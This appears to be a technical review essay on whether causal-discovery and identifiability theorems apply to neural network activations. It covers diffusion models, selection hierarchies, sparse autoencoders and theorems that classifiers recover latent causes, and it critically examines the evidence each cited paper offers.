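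Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, consider two variables related by an invertible function, with no noise at all. Methods that look for independent additive noise cannot tell cause from effect here, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes. Daniušis and colleagues rely on a different assumption, that nature chooses the distribution of the cause and the function separately. The places where the cause is most common should then have no particular tendency to be the places where the function is steep. After rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1, they compute

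$$C = \int_0^1 \log |f'(x)|\, p(x)\, dx$$

and infer that $X$ causes $Y$ if $C$ is negative, and that $Y$ causes $X$ if it is positive.

For example, let $X$ be uniform and $Y = X^2$. Then $C = \log 2 - 1$, or about −0.31, and the method gives the right direction. It works here because $Y$ is concentrated near 0, where the inverse function $\sqrt{y}$ is steepest. If $Y$ were the cause, this would be a coincidence. If $f$ is a straight line, $C$ is 0 and the method gives no answer. Daniušis and colleagues report strong results on real datasets, but *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) describes the approach's practical use as limited to relations with little noise and strong nonlinearity.

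Networks easily meet both of those limits, but they break the main assumption, since training fits the functions to the inputs. For example, if $Y = X^2$ as before but large inputs are more common, with density $p(x) = 2x$, then the slope of the function is also $2x$ and is steepest where the inputs are most frequent. Now $C = \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.19, which gives the wrong result that $Y$ causes $X$. A network could plausibly learn this match between slope and density, because it spreads the activation evenly over its range. In any case, the direction of computation in a feedforward network is already known, so the method isn't needed to find it.

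Determinism can also help identify causal effects. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) show that knowing which variables are functions of their causes, even without knowing the functions, makes it possible to identify some effects that observational data could not otherwise determine. Some of those variables also no longer need to be measured. The results assume a known causal graph, which a network's architecture provides. But they are meant for cases where researchers cannot run the experiment, whereas anyone with access to a network's weights can run it.

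### Where the randomness is real

Some systems built from neural networks do contain exogenous noise. For example, software can draw a language model's next word exactly by adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each word and choosing the word with the highest total. These random numbers are exogenous noise in the textbook sense. The chosen word becomes part of the next input, so a causal model of a whole generated text, with one variable per word, has new noise at every step. The activations within a step are still fixed functions of the words so far, and the noise disappears if the software always chooses the word the model scores highest.

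A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, also has real noise. The standard procedure computes each slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from the previous one $x_t$ as

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is computed by the network and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel and every step. This is a structural causal model with independent noise on each variable. But its variables are the pixels of successive images, and the noise enters between passes through the network. Given $x_t$ and $t$, the activations inside each pass are as deterministic as those of any other network. This matters for attempts to describe diffusion networks as hierarchies of hidden variables, which the next section covers. Some samplers set $\sigma_t$ to zero, and the starting pattern is then the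 only random element.

Dropout is the one common technique that puts independent noise on the units. During training, it sets each activation to 0 with some probability and scales up the rest to compensate. Suppose $X$ is the roll of the die, $Y$ is 1 for an even roll and 0 for an odd one, and $Z = 3Y$, with a dropout probability of one half on both $Y$ and $Z$. After a roll of 4, $Y$ is now 0 or 2, and $Z$ tends to be larger when $Y$ is 2. The two are dependent given $X$, so the PC algorithm keeps the line between them. It also finds the correct line between $X$ and $Y$.

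Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, which leaves the network without noise again. A researcher could leave dropout on, or add independent noise to each unit, and then run causal discovery on the activations. But adding noise to a unit is already an intervention, and a researcher who can do that can test a causal arrow between two units directly by changing one and observing the other.

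## Hierarchies that generate data and layers that build up concepts

Theorems about hidden causes often describe the world as a hierarchy in which general causes produce specific ones, and the most specific produce the data. People describe neural networks as hierarchies too, with early layers that respond to edges, middle layers to eyes and wheels, and late layers to faces and bicycles. The first hierarchy runs from general to specific, while the second runs from specific to general. Reversing one does not generally give the other, so the middle causes may not be found in the middle layers.

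### From causes to data and back

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, give a general form of the classical hierarchy, a structural causal model with exogenous noise on every variable, hidden or observed. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) uses the same kind of model with linear relationships. These hierarchies are not identifiable in general, and *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) notes that earlier identifiability proofs often assumed a tree-like structure. Kong and colleagues allow several paths between two variables, but they require that each hidden variable has at least two pure children (effects with no other direct cause) and that variables with a common direct cause do not influence each other. They also assume that the observed data determine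 every hidden variable and every noise term. Under these and some further technical assumptions, they prove that the data determine the graph and each hidden variable up to an invertible map.

Their method compares one observed variable with all the others. Whatever it shares with them must come through its parents, so this comparison recovers the parents, and the method can then move up a level. This resembles a network computing layer by layer, but the researchers designed the method to climb one level at a time, and ordinary training imposes no such schedule on a network.

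A medical example shows how far the two can come apart. van Oostrum, van Hintum and Ay (2022), in *Inversion of Bayesian Networks*, discuss a model in which flu causes congestion and muscle pain, while hay fever causes only congestion. Suppose that 10% of patients have flu and 20%, independently, have hay fever. Congestion affects 90% of patients with either disease and 10% of the rest. Muscle pain affects 80% of those with flu and 10% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

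| Symptoms | Flu | Hay fever |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion and muscle pain | 75% | 32% |
| Congestion only | 8% | 65% |
| Muscle pain only | 11% | 5% |
| Neither | under 1% | 3% |

Let $C$ and $M$ be 1 if the patient has congestion and muscle pain, and 0 otherwise. A network that reports each disease when it is more likely than not needs only two units:

$$\text{flu} = \text{ReLU}(C + M - 1), \qquad \text{hay fever} = \text{ReLU}(C - M).$$

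The hay fever unit takes muscle pain as an input with a negative weight, although hay fever and muscle pain have no causal connection in the world. Changing $M$ from 0 to 1 for a congested patient switches the unit off, but causing muscle pain in that patient would not cure hay fever. The network needs this connection because muscle pain is evidence of flu, which would explain the congestion.

van Oostrum and colleagues use the example to show that simply reversing the causal arrows gives a graph that cannot represent the correct inference. It needs an extra arrow, either between muscle pain and hay fever or between flu and hay fever. Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, provide an algorithm that finds such reversed graphs without leaving out necessary dependencies.

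The choice of extra arrow matters for anyone who wants to read levels off layers. The two units above use the arrow from muscle pain. A different network could compute flu first and then set

$$\text{hay fever} = \text{ReLU}(C - \text{flu}),$$

which treats hay fever as congestion that flu does not explain. Both networks give the same diagnoses for all four combinations of symptoms. In the second network, flu feeds hay fever and sits a layer earlier, although in the world the diseases are independent and belong to the same level.

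A more general cause can appear in a network before a more specific one. Suppose an outbreak at work raises the risk of flu, and patients report outbreaks on their intake form. The outbreak is above flu in the hierarchy, but the network receives it as an input, before computing anything about flu.

### Concepts as effects of their parts

Selection models turn the arrows of the hierarchy around. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, define a concept as a function of its more detailed parts:

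$$V_l := g_{V_l}(V_{l+1}),$$

where a smaller $l$ means a more abstract level. The concept is an effect of the parts, and the available data include only cases in which it takes certain values. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) describes the resulting difficulty: the selection variables are hidden, and researchers see only the selected cases.

Suppose a workshop picks two wheels at random, each equally likely to be small, medium or large. Of the nine equally likely pairs, a photographer takes pictures only of the three with matching wheels, because only those can become a bicycle. In the photographs, the size of one wheel determines the size of the other, even though neither wheel influenced the other and they had no common cause. The dependence comes from selecting on a common effect of the two sizes, which is whether the pair can become a bicycle.

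Kong and colleagues argue that selection gives a better account of images than the classical hierarchy, which treats the parts as independent once we know the concept. A classical model of a bicycle might draw wheels detached from the frame, unless it has many extra arrows among the parts. They conclude that causal minimality, the principle that the true model is the simplest one that explains the data, favours selection.

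But simplicity does not always favour selection. In the wheel example, a hidden size variable that causes both wheels produces exactly the same photographs and needs two arrows, as many as the selection model. Data can sometimes distinguish selection from a hidden common cause. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* proves this for sequences, under structural conditions that include nothing later influencing anything earlier.

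The selection equation has the same form as the equation for a network layer, $h_\ell = \phi_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. Each concept is a deterministic function of more detailed values, and the arrows run from parts to wholes. Selection models therefore look like a better match for feedforward computation than classical hierarchies do.

A network does not select its inputs. It computes activations for a picture of two mismatched wheels as it would for any other picture, whereas the selection model excludes such a pair from the data. In the selection model, $g_{V_l}$ describes how parts make up a concept in the world, while $\phi_\ell$ is trained to do well on a task. A network could therefore learn to recognise bicycles by the road beneath them instead of by their parts.

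### What the 2025 theorem assumes and proves

The theorem of Kong and colleagues concerns visual concepts $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ that lie between a caption and an image. It relies on these conditions:

- **Informativeness.** At each level, the concepts $Z_l$ and some independent exogenous variables $\varepsilon_l$ together determine the image, and the image determines them, through a smooth function with a smooth inverse.
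- **Smooth density.** The probability density of each level, given the level above, is smooth.
- **Sufficient variability.** If a concept has $n$ parts, it takes at least $n + 1$ values that affect the distribution of the parts in sufficiently different ways.
- **Sparse connectivity.** For every part, there is some set of higher concepts that have only that part in common.

Suppose a second model satisfies the first two conditions, produces the same distribution of images, and gives no concept more parts than it really has. The theorem then guarantees that, at every level, the second model's concepts match the true ones component by component, up to the order of the components and a function of one variable applied to each.

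The proof starts with the caption, which plays the role of the auxiliary variable in nonlinear ICA. Suppose that different parts of the caption vary the kind of bicycle, car and jet ski. Bicycles have wheels and handlebars, cars have wheels and doors, and jet skis have handlebars and a seat. Varying the bicycle reveals the block that contains wheels and handlebars, and varying the car reveals the block that contains wheels and doors. Only wheels are in both blocks, so the intersection isolates them. Bicycles and jet skis isolate handlebars in the same way.

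Doors belong only to cars here, so no intersection isolates them, and a learned coordinate could mix doors with wheels. Each of these caption variables also needs at least three values because it has two parts, so a word that is only present or absent would not be enough. Once the proof has identified one level, it uses that level in place of the caption to identify the next. Kong and colleagues give a similar example of failure, in which a model learns knights and horses as one concept if they always appear together.

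The sufficient variability condition conflicts with the selection equation. The condition compares the density of the same parts under several values of the concept. If the concept is an exact function of its parts, each combination of parts has density zero under all values but one. For example, two medium wheels match, so they can never occur under "mismatched". The condition can therefore hold only if the link between parts and concept is noisy.

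Kong and colleagues in fact state the theorem for the sampling process, which draws each level at random given the level above:

$$Z_l \sim P(Z_l \mid Z_{l-1}).$$

This process runs from general to specific and is random at every level, like a classical hierarchy. The theorem therefore covers a process less like a feedforward network than the definition of a selection model suggests. Kong and colleagues also assume faithfulness, which exact functions tend to violate, as explained in the previous section.

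### Are noise levels the levels of a hierarchy?

Kong and colleagues tested their approach mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that generates images from text. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at timestep 899 of the denoising process, where the image is almost pure noise, at timestep 500, and at timestep 100, where the image is nearly finished. Each autoencoder had 5,120 directions, of which 10 could be active at a time. They then recorded which features were among the most active on 10,000 captions and ran the PC algorithm on these yes-or-no records to obtain a graph.

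In one graph, a feature from timestep 899 responds to a cat's whole face, one from timestep 500 to the centre of the face, and two from timestep 100 to the eyes and the mouth. Kong and colleagues interpret these timesteps as levels of the hierarchy, from abstract to detailed. They reason that each denoising step works like an autoencoder, in that it extracts a representation from a noisy image and uses it to make a cleaner one. Heavy noise hides fine details, so the representation extracted from a very noisy image should contain only general concepts.

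This is assumed without proof. Noise levels and the activations of a denoising network do not appear in the theorem. The theorem would apply only if the activations at the three timesteps were the hidden variables of a model that satisfies its conditions, and training a network to remove noise does not ensure that.

The autoencoders also do not enforce the sparsity that the theorem requires, which is a limit on how many parts each concept has in the graph. They limit how many features are active at once, which Kong and colleagues describe as an approximation. When the researchers varied this limit at timestep 500 on 100 pictures of pandas, the features covered 26% of the picture with 4 active features, 48% with 10 and 37% with 100. This comparison helps in choosing the limit but does not test whether the features are the true concepts.

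As evidence that timesteps match levels, they measured how much of the picture the most active feature covered in 1,000 samples. They also generated images from 10,000 captions with and without that feature, and compared them using LPIPS, a standard measure of visual difference, and CLIP, a measure of similarity in content.

| Timestep | Share of picture covered | Visual difference after removal | Similarity in content after removal |
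|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.220 | 0.948 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

Both measurements fit the hierarchy, but they also have simpler explanations. A change at timestep 899 has almost the whole process left to spread, while a change at timestep 100 has very little. Any step-by-step process that builds on its earlier results would show this pattern, and the comparison includes no random change of the same size to rule out this explanation. A change that covers more of the picture also isn't necessarily more abstract. An orange tint can cover a whole photograph, while a more abstract concept, such as a person in the distance, may cover only a few pixels.

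Steering gives more direct evidence. When Kong and colleagues strengthened the feature for the whole face, the entire face changed, and when they strengthened the one for the eyes, only the eyes changed. This shows that the later computation depends on these features and that they have roughly the effects their labels suggest.

Steering does not support the selection model's arrows, however, which run from parts to concept. If a concept is an effect of its parts, setting the concept by hand should leave the parts unchanged, just as labelling two mismatched wheels "bicycle" does not resize them. But changing the face feature in Stable Diffusion also changes the eyes, so the generator works from the whole to the parts, as a classical hierarchy does. Steering also does not establish that "cat face" is a cause of the photographs that the model learned from.

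The arrows between features are even weaker evidence. The sampler adds fresh noise between timesteps, which avoids the worst problems of running the PC algorithm on a deterministic network. But the caption influences features at all three timesteps and is not in the graph, so two features could be connected only because both respond to the word "cat". Researchers could check an arrow by changing the feature at its start and measuring the feature at its end, but the steering tests measure changes in the finished picture instead.

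The features are useful in practice, whatever their status. Kong and colleagues used prompts designed to make the model produce nudity and measured how often a detector found it. On the P4D prompt set, this rate was 98.7% for the original model and 0.66% after they steered against the relevant feature. ConceptSteer, an earlier method that also uses sparse autoencoders, reduced it to 1.99%. On Flux.1-Schnell, a newer model with a different architecture, steering reduced the P4D rate from 27.15% to 3.31%.

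The paper claims the best results on every benchmark, but its own figures do not support this. The competing method MACE has a lower average on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, 0.70% against 1.05%. On the UnlearnDiffAtk set, eight of the 14 competitors have lower rates than the paper's method, which has 2.11%. Seven competitors' figures for that set exactly match their figures for another benchmark, which suggests a copying error, but three of the other seven still do better than the paper's method.

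Matching the edit to a timestep also seems to help. When tabby stripes were added to a cat's face, the edited picture had a similarity of 0.93 to the original, against 0.83 for a sparse autoencoder without the hierarchy. For replacing a rock with a tree stump, the figures were 0.96 and 0.95, a difference within the reported spread. These results show that the timing of an intervention matters, but that would be true of a step-by-step generator even if its timesteps did not correspond to levels of causes.

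### Selection states in reasoning traces

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies selection models to the written steps that a language model produces before its answer. An observed problem description $P$ leads to hidden discrete states $S$, which lead to the observed text $D$. The states stand for skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, such as deciding which earlier result to use next. The text is sampled from the top down, but the arrows in the model run from the text up to the states.

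This result explicitly assumes determinism. Each state is the coarsest exact summary of its parts, so it ignores every difference between them that is irrelevant to the rest of the trace. The result avoids the conflict in the theorem about images because its states are discrete and its proof works differently.

In a simple example of the proof, a step can begin with "add", "plus", "subtract" or "minus", and the rest of the trace depends only on the operation. The proof uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that word. The "add" and "plus" rows are identical, and so are the "subtract" and "minus" rows. The table is therefore a mixture of two simple patterns, which implies a hidden state with two values. Merging the words with identical rows gives the states "addition" and "subtraction".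 The proof then treats these states as observed and repeats the argument one level up.

Under the theorem's conditions, the distribution of traces determines the hidden states and their connections, up to the names of the states. The conditions include that faithfulness holds, that each state has a distinctive clue in the text, and that each value of a state affects the rest of the trace differently.

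The theorem therefore identifies structure in the text. It has no term for a network's weights or activations, and two networks that produced the same distribution of traces would have the same states, even if they worked differently inside. The table does not determine even the direction of the arrows, since the table would be the same if the operation caused the choice of word.

Identification also requires seeing enough of the distribution. Kong and colleagues prove that if example solutions show only some of the valid traces, even unlimited examples cannot distinguish the true distribution from one that lacks the missing traces. They argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, can reveal more. Suppose a step occurs in 20% of attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 30% without it. The step then occurs in a third of the successful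 attempts, so rewarding success makes it more common. If the model never tries the step, rewarding success cannot make it more common.

One test of these ideas used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on string puzzles built from 24 skills and 10 routing rules. After learning from example solutions with three steps, the model solved 4.8% of new four-step puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single-step puzzles raised this to 14.8%, and on three-step puzzles to 42.6%. This is good evidence that practice with combinations helps a model handle new combinations. But the scores depend only on the final answers, so they do not show that the network represents the skills separately.

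Kong and colleagues also compared two versions of an existing model, Qwen3-4B, on 643 maths problems. A language model labelled the skills in each trace, and the version with more reinforcement learning used a greater variety of short skill sequences. This analysis, too, covers only the written traces. In the string puzzles, the researchers know which skill and routing rule each step requires, so they could look for those variables in the activations and test them by swapping.

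## Theorems that say a trained network recovers the causes

The theorem about reasoning traces identifies structure in the text, but other theorems concern the trained network itself. Researchers assume that latent causes produced the data, then prove that when a network is trained to predict labels from the data, its last activation at the optimum contains the causes up to a linear map. This property is called structural identifiability. The proofs don't require exogenous noise on the units, so they apply to deterministic networks. These results are the strongest argument for applying theorems about data to activations.

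### From contrastive learning to classification

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) proves an early result of this kind. In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered versions of one picture along with other pictures, all without labels. The loss is low when the network's activations for the two versions are similar to each other and different from its activations for the other pictures. If the causes are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere and two versions of a picture have causes close together, a network that minimises the loss recovers the causes up to a linear map.

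Engineers often discard the last few layers after such training. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that the guarantee therefore doesn't cover the layer that engineers keep. The paper extends the result to ordinary classifiers, which learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

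In their model, each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ of length 1, and the causes of its members scatter around that vector on the sphere with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$. A larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\kappa\, v_{c'} \cdot z}}.$$

The output layer of a classifier computes this kind of expression, so a network whose last activation is $z$ can match the true probabilities. Reizinger and colleagues prove that the last activation is a linear function of $z$ in every network that minimises the loss, if there are enough classes and their vectors point in sufficiently varied directions.

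### Zhou and Klindt's theorems

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, drop the sphere and keep the form of the probabilities. The causes $z$ produce the input through a continuous, invertible function $x = g(z)$, and the labels are log-linear in the causes:

$$p(y \mid z) = \text{softmax}(W^* z)_y.$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network has a last activation $h$ with $m$ coordinates and predicts $\text{softmax}(Uh)$, where $U$ holds the output weights. This setting covers both labels that produce causes, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it, and causes that produce labels, as when an annotator labels a photograph.

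Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Zhou and Klindt shift the rows of $W^*$ to average zero. The rank of the result, $n'$, is the number of independent combinations of causes on which the labels depend. If $m \ge n'$, every optimum satisfies

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0.$$

The activation is a linear function of the causes plus a remainder $\nu$ that has no effect on the output.

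Take two causes, three classes and three neurons, with class scores $z_1$, $z_2$ and $-(z_1 + z_2)$. For the causes $(1, 0)$ the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Here $n' = 2$, so three neurons are enough. One optimal network has

$$h = \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \\ \nu(z) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

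The third neuron can compute $z_1 z_2$, the cosine of $z_1$ or any other continuous function of the causes, because its output weights are all zero and its value therefore doesn't affect the loss.

The free part can be spread across several neurons. If the activation is $(z_1 + \nu,\; z_2 + \nu,\; \nu)$ and the rows of $U$ are $(1, 0, -1)$, $(0, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1, 2)$, the scores are again correct, although $\nu$ affects all three neurons. A researcher who has the weights can find the unused direction, $(1, 1, 1)$, and remove it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the raw activations would have to reconstruct $\nu$ along with the causes.

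The rest of the activation has much less freedom. Cross-entropy equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the labels plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Some network reaches a divergence of zero, so every optimal network must. The log-ratios of the class probabilities then have to agree with the true ones:

$$(u_1 - u_3) \cdot h = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad (u_2 - u_3) \cdot h = z_1 + 2z_2,$$

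where $u_y$ is the row of $U$ for class $y$. These equations make the part of $h$ that reaches the output linear in $z$. Roeder and others used the same subtraction to compare two networks. Zhou and Klindt put the true process in place of one of the networks, which turns a result about consistency into one about correctness. The linear map stays unknown, since neurons that carry $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ would do as well.

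The theorem guarantees only that the network recovers the combinations of causes that the labels depend on. Suppose the robot pictures are labeled "left" or "not left", and the log-odds of "left" are proportional to the gap between robot and ball. Then $n' = 1$, and the network has to represent the gap but need not represent the two positions separately. The position of the tree can be part of $\nu$ or be missing.

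#### Too few neurons

Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generically nonlinear if $m < n'$. In the example with three classes, suppose the layer has one neuron, whose value is $z_1$. This value is 0 for both of the causes $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -5)$, so the network must predict the same probabilities for both. But the second class has a true probability of 99.3% for one of them, and the third class has 99.3% for the other. A nonlinear neuron could take different values for the two, which would let the network predict both better. Any linear encoder that is too narrow has the same problem, because it is constant along some line on which the true probabilities change. The theorem doesn't imply that a narrow layer loses the causes entirely, and it doesn't determine how far from linear the layer will be.

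#### One cause per neuron

A linear map can mix the causes across neurons. Zhou and Klindt rule this out for a special case where labels produce the causes, the causes are non-negative and exponentially distributed within each class, and there are exactly as many neurons as causes. Activations must also be non-negative, as with ReLU units, and training must reach the network with the smallest average squared activation among the optimal networks.

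A small calculation shows why energy matters. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent with mean 1 and variance 1, and let a neuron carry $az_1 + bz_2$. Its energy is its variance plus its squared mean:

$$a^2 + b^2 + (a + b)^2.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the variance is 1 and the energy is 2. With $a = b = 1/\sqrt{2}$, the variance is still 1 but the energy is 3, so mixing raises the energy. Opposite signs, $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = -1/\sqrt{2}$, would lower the energy to 1, but then the neuron would sometimes be negative. Zhou and Klindt fix the total variance within classes because a network could otherwise lower the energy by shrinking all its activations and enlarging its output weights.

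The result needs another unusual condition, that the distribution of the causes has the same entropy in every class. Without it, the scores contain an extra constant for each class, which an output layer with no constant terms cannot supply.

#### Sparse causes

Zhou and Klindt's last theorem covers labels that depend on fewer combinations than there are causes. If there are three causes and the labels depend only on $z_1 + z_3$ and $z_2 + z_3$, two neurons can be enough to predict the labels, but a linear decoder cannot recover three causes from two numbers. If at most one cause is active at a time, however, the values of the two sums identify it. The values $(2, 0)$ must come from $z_1 = 2$, $(0, 2)$ from $z_2 = 2$, and $(2, 2)$ from $z_3 = 2$. If two causes could be active at once, $(2, 2)$ could also come from $z_1 = z_2 = 2$.

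If at most $k$ causes are active and no non-zero combination of $2k$ or fewer causes cancels in the labels, the optimal network keeps every sparse pattern distinct. Zhou and Klindt suggest that this explains why sparse autoencoders work.

That explanation has two gaps. First, the theorem recovers $z$ as the unique sparse solution of an equation that contains the matrix $A$, which an interpretability researcher does not know. An autoencoder has to learn $A$ from the activations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can. Second, the theorem puts the compression in the labels, whereas researchers usually suppose that a network packs many features into a layer with fewer neurons. In the theorem, the labels depend on only $n'$ combinations of the causes, and the layer has room for all of them. If the labels depended on every cause separately and there were more causes than neurons, the theorem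 about narrow layers would apply, and it predicts a nonlinear representation.

### Tests on simulated and trained networks

Reizinger and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data, using 1,000 samples and a network with the right number of coordinates. They measured how much of the variance in the true causes a linear map could predict from the learned activation.

| Causes | Classes | Distribution around the class vector | Variance predicted |
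|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, $\kappa = 10$ | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | As assumed, $\kappa = 10$ | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | As assumed, $\kappa = 10$ | 82.1% |
| 5 | 10 | As assumed, $\kappa = 10$ | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, $\kappa = 50$ | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |
| 5 | 100 | Normal | 99.6% |

The first five rows satisfy the assumptions about the data, so the theorem predicts 100% for all of them. The shortfall comes from training on a finite sample without reaching the exact optimum. It is already large with 20 causes, and a language model's data would presumably have thousands.

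Zhou and Klindt simulated five causes and 100 classes. The learned activation was almost perfectly linear in the causes. To test whether each neuron represented a single cause, they paired neurons with causes and averaged the correlations, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. After a million training steps with ReLU outputs, three of ten runs scored above 0.9. With a weight decay of 0.03 (a penalty on large weights), all ten did, and the median score was 0.987.

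Some of the theorem's conditions mattered much more than others in these runs. Flipping a cause's sign with probability 0.1 reduced alignment to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 to 0.049. Unequal entropies across classes lowered it to 0.662. Removing the non-negativity constraint but keeping weight decay left alignment at 0.968, so weight decay may have much of the effect that non-negative activations have in the theorem. Linear recovery was more robust, at 0.960 even with unequal entropies.

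To test the result about narrow layers, they fixed $n' = 8$ and varied the number of neurons from 2 to 10. With fewer than 8 neurons, a nonlinear encoder always came closer to the true probabilities than a linear one, and with 8 or more, both matched them almost exactly.

Zhou and Klindt tested sparse recovery in an easier setting than the theorem's. They trained a linear encoder directly on 16 causes, with no mixing function to undo, and made the labels depend on eight combinations of them. With one to three active causes, a sparse decoder that knew $A$ recovered the causes almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder recovered about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, the relevant case for sparse autoencoders because it had to find $A$ itself, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with one active cause and did notably worse with two or three.

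#### Real images and real activations

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in standard image datasets, then tried to predict other factors linearly from the networks' activations. On Shapes3D, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the object's size and 0.93 with its orientation, compared with 0.21 and 0.04 for predictions from the raw pixels. On real photographs of a robot arm, the correlations for the two position coordinates were 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from the raw pixels.

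The theorems do not explain these good results. In dSprites, another of the sets, the classes are three shapes. Three classes can fix at most two directions of the activation, and a shape's class does not depend on its position in the picture. Yet the network's activation predicted both coordinates of the position with a correlation of 0.99, so the position must have been preserved in the part of the activation that the loss does not constrain. An untrained network might preserve it too, but for these sets the researchers compared their results only with raw pixels.

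Reizinger and colleagues included untrained networks when they tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Human annotators had marked each picture for properties such as being darker than usual. Linear decoders predicted most of these marks better than chance, though a few were also predictable from an untrained network. They acknowledge that the marks are probably not the true causes.

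Zhou and Klindt could not measure the causes behind real activations, so they tested an indirect prediction. If two networks have both recovered individual causes, a neuron that cleanly represents a cause in one network should have a counterpart in the other. They automatically scored each neuron's interpretability and found its highest correlation with any neuron in the other network. Across four vision networks, more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.099 and 0.312).

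This is evidence that different networks learn consistent representations, which need not be correct. A neuron that responds to printed text would probably be easy to interpret and have counterparts in other networks even if the theorem were false. The theorem also does not cover several of the activations, which came from a layer two steps before the output in one vision network, units inside the final block in the language models, and another vision network trained without labels.

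### Predicting the next word

A language model's output layer is a classifier whose labels are the possible next words. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, apply the idea to this case without assuming that the text determines its causes. In their model, discrete concepts $c$, such as language or topic, produce both the context $x$ and the next word $y$, which are independent given the concepts. They argue that the last activation is then approximately

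$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where $i$ runs over every combination of concept values. The activation therefore reflects how probable each combination is, given the context.

Suppose the concept is the language of the text. In French, the next word is "le" 10% of the time and "the" 0.1% of the time, and these percentages are reversed in English. The log-odds of "le" against "the" are a weighted difference of the activation's coordinates, and we can compare them with the log-odds that the text is French.

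| Probability that the text is French | Log-odds of French | Log-odds of "le" against "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.91 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.51 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 4.60 |

The relation is close to linear while the language is uncertain. Once the context makes the language clear, the log-odds of French keep growing, but the log-odds of the words and the activation in this direction level off.

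Liu and colleagues obtain their approximation in a limit where several errors vanish. One condition is that for each pair of words used in the argument, $\log p(c \mid x, y_i) - \log p(c \mid x, y_0)$ is at most some $\delta$ in size, and $\delta$ goes to zero. Under their own model, Bayes' rule turns this difference into

$$\log\frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{p(y_0 \mid c)} - \log\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}.$$

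If $\delta$ is small for every value of $c$, the relative odds of the two words are nearly the same whatever the concepts are. The words "le" and "the" are far from meeting this condition, because their log-odds differ by 9.2 between French and English, so $\delta$ must be at least 4.6. Words that do meet it carry almost no information about the concepts, and an activation determined by their odds would hardly change from one context to another. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the concept values that are relevant to the context, but the other values also contribute to the error, and this restriction would leave them uncontrolled. The formula is a plausible approximation in cases like the one in the table, but the proof gives it little support.

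The experiments on real models are also hard to interpret. The researchers used 27 pairs of expressions that differ in one binary concept, such as gender. For each concept, they computed the difference between the two activations and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them. In the Pythia and Llama models, each classifier's weights pointed along the difference for its own concept and not the others, as the researchers predicted. But a classifier trained to separate two activations tends to point along the difference between them anyway, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

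They then searched four kinds of sparse autoencoder for the feature that best matched each classifier's output. The average correlations were all below 0.8. Choosing the best match among many features tends to inflate the correlation, so these averages are generous estimates of how well the autoencoders isolated these concepts.

### The premises applied to language models

Together, these results give an argument that a trained language model represents the latent causes of its text. It has five premises:

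- The input determines the causes.
- The probabilities of the next word depend on the causes log-linearly.
- Training reaches the optimum.
- The possible next words are diverse enough.
- The last layer is wide enough.

If all five premises hold, the last activation contains the causes that affect the next word, up to a linear map. The diversity premise is the easiest to defend, because language models have far more possible next words than coordinates, but the other four are all doubtful.

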